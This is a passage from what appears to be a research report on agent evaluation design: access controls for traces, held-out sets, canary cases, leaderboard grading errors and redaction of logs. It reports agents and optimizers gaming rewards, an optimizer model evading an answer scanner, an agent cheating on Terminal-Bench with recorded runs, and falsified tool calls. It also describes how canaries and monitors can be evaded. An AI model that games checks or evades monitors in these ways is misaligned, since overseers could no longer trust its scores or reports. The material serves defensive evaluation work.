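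Repairing the reward worked better than the best penalty. The repair was unusually easy because the researchers had created the loophole themselves and only had to change one number. Noticing the problem from the scores would have been harder, because the study's overall performance score, which counts detail only once, was still higher for the biographies full of invented facts (1.46) than for those from training with the best judge (1.25).

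Repairing loopholes also puts some pressure on the evidence reviewers use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that using visible reasoning to find and patch loopholes may shape that reasoning over several training runs. Developers close the loopholes that reviewers notice, so later models can exploit only those that reviewers missed. This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from a penalty, because it acts once per repair and not on every run. Developers can watch for it by retesting the reviewer on gaming that people have found by other means.

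## Deciding who may read and write each record

A developer repairing a faulty task needs to see the trace, the expected answer and the grader's decision together. The agent taking the test should see almost none of this. One archive can serve both if it keeps the complete record and a program shows each reader only the parts their role requires.

The table shows one way to divide read and write rights for the date test. Here the date parser is one of the search tasks, other date programs make up the held-out set, and the grader also runs some tests that the agent can't see.

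| Record | Agent | Optimizer | Grader | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-set traces | No. It could copy an earlier edit. | Read. They show that an agent saw the faulty month table and ignored it. | No. It needs only the submitted file. | Read. The edit shows whether the agent repaired the parser. |
| Held-out traces | No. It could copy an earlier edit. | No. It could fit the harness to the final test. | No. It needs only the submitted file. | Read. Somebody has to look for cheating and faulty tasks. |
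| Expected answers | Visible tests only. The error message helps it find the bug. | Search set only. They help it tell an agent's mistake from a grader's. | Read. It compares them with the program's output. | Read. A special case stands out only beside the tested date. |
| Scores | Its own visible tests only. It has to know whether the repair worked. | Search set only. It has to compare harnesses. | Write. It produces them. | Read. Odd patterns suggest which runs to open. |
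| The log itself | No writing. It could hide the edit. | No writing. It could raise a stored score. | Add its verdict, labelled as the grader's. | Add notes in a separate file. Changes would destroy evidence. |

A recorder outside the agent's environment writes the rest of the log, ideally to an append-only store.

These rights belong to roles, so they offer little protection when one person has several roles. A developer who reviews held-out traces and then revises the harness has in effect shown those traces to the optimizer. The developer could wait until after the last revision to review the held-out set, or leave that review to somebody else.

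### Evo-Bench: answers for the optimizer only

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a language model can improve another agent's harness. The optimizer works with 160 search tasks and can read their expected answers, traces and scores. The final test uses 448 other tasks from the same five benchmarks.

Each of the agent's runs takes place in a separate sandbox with an empty folder, a fixed copy of the harness, and a version of the task without the answer or scoring fields. The optimizer can change the harness and its own notes, but not the scorer, the task list, or the count of attempts. The final test begins only after the researchers freeze the harness, and none of its results go back to the optimizer.

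An optimizer that has read an answer could still pass it to the agent by writing it into the harness code. Huang and colleagues forbid this and scan the code and traces for it. A copied answer would also be useless on the 448 other tasks, but knowledge of the source benchmarks could help. The best harness, by GPT-5.6 Sol, had separate procedures for the two office benchmarks, although its score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. Access rules don't prevent such specialization, so tests in a changed format are still necessary.

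Some of the tasks require web searches, so Huang and colleagues can't cut the agent off from the internet. Instead, a program scans what the web and shell tools return for known benchmark answers. A failed search isn't penalized, but if an answer reaches the agent, the attempt scores zero. Since an agent could disguise what it found, a model also reviews the complete traces of the optimizer and the agent. This reviewer caught one optimizer model, MiniMax M3, evading the scanner, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero. They don't report how often the reviewer is wrong.

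### Wahi's separation of roles

Wahi gives the optimizer much less access. Only the orchestrator can open files, run tests or apply changes. One model diagnoses the failed search cases, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. These models have no tools and see only the text that the orchestrator sends them. The orchestrator takes only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases, not the individual failures. If the search score rises but this rate doesn't, the orchestrator records a warning about overfitting.

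Simple programs check each draft before the Teacher sees it. They reject any draft that adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's format. They usually also reject a draft that edits more than two instructions. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. If a draft passes both reviews, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the search cases, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

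In about fifty rounds across ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

Wahi describes each of these as a harmful change prevented, but that is doubtful for the two with too many examples. The optimizer's instructions allowed three examples, but the check allowed only one, so it rejected changes that followed the instructions.

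The six reversals are more informative, because the Teacher had approved all six changes. One of those changes lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases therefore caught more than any other check, but its reliability depends on the labels and the judge behind the pass rate. When a wrong label made an agent's tax rules look like a mistake, deleting the rules raised the score, so the deletion would have passed this check.

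### Canary cases

A canary case has an expected answer that no honest agent would give. For example, a hidden date test could list 2028-05-17 as the expected output for "3 May 2028". A correct parser would fail this test, so a program that passes it has almost certainly obtained the stored answer. Wahi treats a perfect score on a suite that contains a canary case as a reason for an audit.

A canary can reveal a leak even when no one knows how the answers got out. It misses an agent that copies only some of the answers or deliberately fails the suspicious one. It also has to stay out of the optimizer's feedback, or the optimizer may treat the agent's correct answer as a fault to fix. A hidden check is probably safer than a task the agent can see is impossible, because impossible tasks were an important cause of the cheating in the Hugging Face incident.

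### What Wahi leaves unsolved

The Teacher is itself a model judge, so it has the weaknesses the design was meant to limit. It can return a draft up to three times, and the optimizer retains its objections, so an accepted draft may be better or may only be better at passing the Teacher's review. The check for forbidden instructions catches only the phrasings on its list.

Wahi lists eleven ways evaluation went wrong and has no mechanical remedy for three of them. In one case, a clause contained an illegal three-year term and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, and the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

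### HarnessOpt-Bench: three levels of access

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues let the optimizer read traces for the development cases, an average score for the validation cases, and nothing for the test cases. A server outside the optimizer's sandbox holds the test cases and login credentials and enforces the limits on evaluation, so the rules don't depend on the optimizer following its instructions. The system also saves every version of the harness for later audit.

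An average hides individual results only if it covers many cases. The optimizer can choose which validation cases to run, so it can learn a case's score by running that case alone. The median optimizer requested only eight evaluations, so most can't have learned much this way. Even so, the best validation score in a search was usually higher than the final test score, either because of overfitting or because the validation and test cases differed. Ursekar and colleagues call the benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof". They suggest slightly varying the cases, tools and grader from run to run so that an optimizer can't rely on their quirks.

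### What the restrictions cost

Hiding search-set traces makes failures harder to diagnose. In Evo-Bench, one optimizer added a malformed component that crashed the agent on 159 of 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3 out of 100. From that score alone, an optimizer could tell that something was badly wrong, but not what to fix. Lee and colleagues' optimizer also got much better search results with full traces than with scores or summaries. A developer with a good held-out set therefore has little reason to hide the search traces.

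Restricting the agent also has drawbacks. Four cases timed out after Wahi removed the agent's file tools. An instruction not to call missing tools, added at the end of the prompt's section on resources, fixed two of them. The other two passed only after Wahi moved the instruction to the top and stated that it took priority.

Holding out more tasks leaves the optimizer fewer to learn from. HarnessOpt-Bench splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 17 for development, 36 for validation and 36 for the final test. The optimizer can study only the 17 development tasks in detail, and each test task still accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the final score.

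Wahi's largest suite, with 81 search cases and 19 held-out cases, has the same problem. After optimization, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases. Wahi doesn't hold out any cases from suites of fewer than 20.

Evo-Bench has a larger test set because Huang and colleagues selected tasks from 2,329 candidates in public benchmarks. Testing each candidate with 12 harnesses took at least 27,948 runs. Answers to public benchmark tasks may already be on the web, so the scanner had more to check with the larger test set.

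Checking a proposed change takes far fewer tokens than running the test cases. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while running the 100 test cases took about 45 million.

### What outsiders found in open logs

If only a benchmark's maintainers can read the traces, nobody else can catch the maintainers' mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues publish the traces from their leaderboard, HAL, and other researchers have used them to check its results.

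On the 41 HAL airline tasks that involve the booking database, a general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. It graded 98% of the specialized harness's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose one's, and the leaderboard counted the ungraded conversations as failures.

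Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved traces, and the general harness's average rose from 30% to 43%, the same as the other harness's. The general harness still scored lower with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Much of the increase came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the average rose only from 28% to 33%.

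In another error, 68% of the 2,334 airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. To work out the correct result, the grader had replayed the expected actions through the same program the agent used, and the program added them to the agent's list of actions. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, but its record showed the complete solution. A reviewer could mistake the grader's work for the agent's, and a model trained on these records would be trained partly on the answer key. Labeling each entry with who wrote it would prevent the reviewer's mistake and make it possible to filter out the solutions before training.

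Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers confirmed these errors and a third one in the reported costs. They added notices to the leaderboard but left the archived numbers unchanged. Liu's analysis could be corrected too, because its method was published. The first version missed 73 graded conversations, and Liu later posted a correction.

Other researchers have used the same archive for different questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses 29,923 HAL runs to separate the effects of models, harnesses and benchmarks. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and Su (2026) examined nine HAL configurations for leaks. They judged that none of the 27 possible channels was closed and confirmed incidents in four configurations, but their evidence doesn't show that leaks raised the scores.

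A leaderboard can expose some errors without publishing traces. Liu proposes printing the share of graded runs beside each score. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have questioned the comparison. But this works only for faults that somebody has thought to count. Liu found the misattributed actions only because the raw logs were available to compare with the action lists.

### Keeping answers out of circulation

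A trace of a successful run contains a worked solution, which is why OB-1 could use recorded runs to cheat on Terminal-Bench. Published traces can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the solutions without searching for them.

Kapoor and colleagues encrypt HAL's traces to keep out automated scrapers, and provide a script that decrypts them with a fixed passphrase. The encryption should work against ordinary web crawlers, but it doesn't stop an agent with internet access and a command line from running the script, or a person from reposting the decrypted files.

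*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of the high scores of web research agents to leaked benchmark answers. It recommends stricter control of access to benchmarks and a ban on redistributing their questions. It also recommends that companies disclose their agents' search queries and the pages they retrieved, because leaks are hard to detect from a summary with a few links. These aims can conflict, since a trace that shows where an agent found an answer can also help others find it.

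Publishing traces later can reduce the conflict. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, proposes rotating its tasks or delaying their release, and retiring any that leak. A benchmark that rotates its tasks could publish the traces for each set when it retires that set. Outsiders would then find errors only after people had relied on the scores, unless some reviewers had earlier access.

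### Removing secrets and personal data

Traces from ordinary work can contain passwords, customer data and private code. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) searched 45 real coding sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records. Only 208 were definite matches for access tokens, and these contained just five different tokens. But the suspicious records came from 16 of the 45 sessions, so dropping a few sessions wouldn't have removed them all.

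Their prototype removes sensitive material before storage. It keeps only an approved list of fields for each type of event, replaces anything that looks like a credential with a placeholder, and leaves out messages, commands and tool output by default. The resulting log took up a fifth of the space and contained no matches for credentials.

Readers of a log like this can still tell whether an agent ran a test after its last edit. For the date parser, however, they would see that the agent changed `dates.py` but would not see the special case. The log is suitable for broad access, but somebody has to keep the full trace so reviewers can investigate gaming.

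*ClawProBench* can redact less because its tasks are synthetic. The published files omit local paths, provider settings and authentication data, which reviewers seldom need to judge a run.

Access is harder to decide when companies turn customers' traces into test cases. Trivedy (2026) of LangChain, which sells a service for storing traces, recommends this practice in *Better Harness*. Failures in real use become tests, the optimizer reads the traces of those tests, and a person reviews its changes. The method includes a held-out set but no step for removing customers' data. A company that follows it should add that step before the optimizer receives the traces, because a customer's name or address could otherwise end up in a prompt.

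### Gated access in practice

Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their scores. In May 2026 there was still no common protocol for redacting logs or controlling access to them. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to release the logs of their own evaluations by default, with gated access where contamination, trade secrets or privacy are a concern.

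Gated access works poorly if the owner also chooses what reviewers see. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found the falsified tool calls only after they had transcripts outside OpenAI's first selection. A company could reduce this problem by committing in advance to a count and a hash of the complete archive and letting reviewers draw their own samples. It could still redact secrets, but reviewers would know how many records they hadn't seen.

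### How long to keep traces

Some monitoring tools keep only the last 24 hours or about the last two megabytes of a session. In Khan and K S's sample, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted longer than a day, and 48% of the data lay beyond the size limit. When one session reused another's files, the median gap was 8.8 days, so a one-day limit would often delete the record of where a file came from.

Longer storage also keeps personal data at risk for longer. An operator can delete the full text on a set date and keep only its hashes, but then nobody can investigate a new suspicion that depends on the deleted text. For a held-out test, it makes sense to keep the full traces at least as long as people use the scores.

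Old traces are useful only with the right grader. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, lets users regrade saved runs with newer code. When Liu did this, the scores of four files fell by 59 to 82 points because the new code misread how the agents had run. The program printed the new scores without stopping. An archive should therefore record the grader's version as well as the score. Liu also recommends storing a list of known errors in the archive, since a notice on a website doesn't reach someone who has already downloaded the files.
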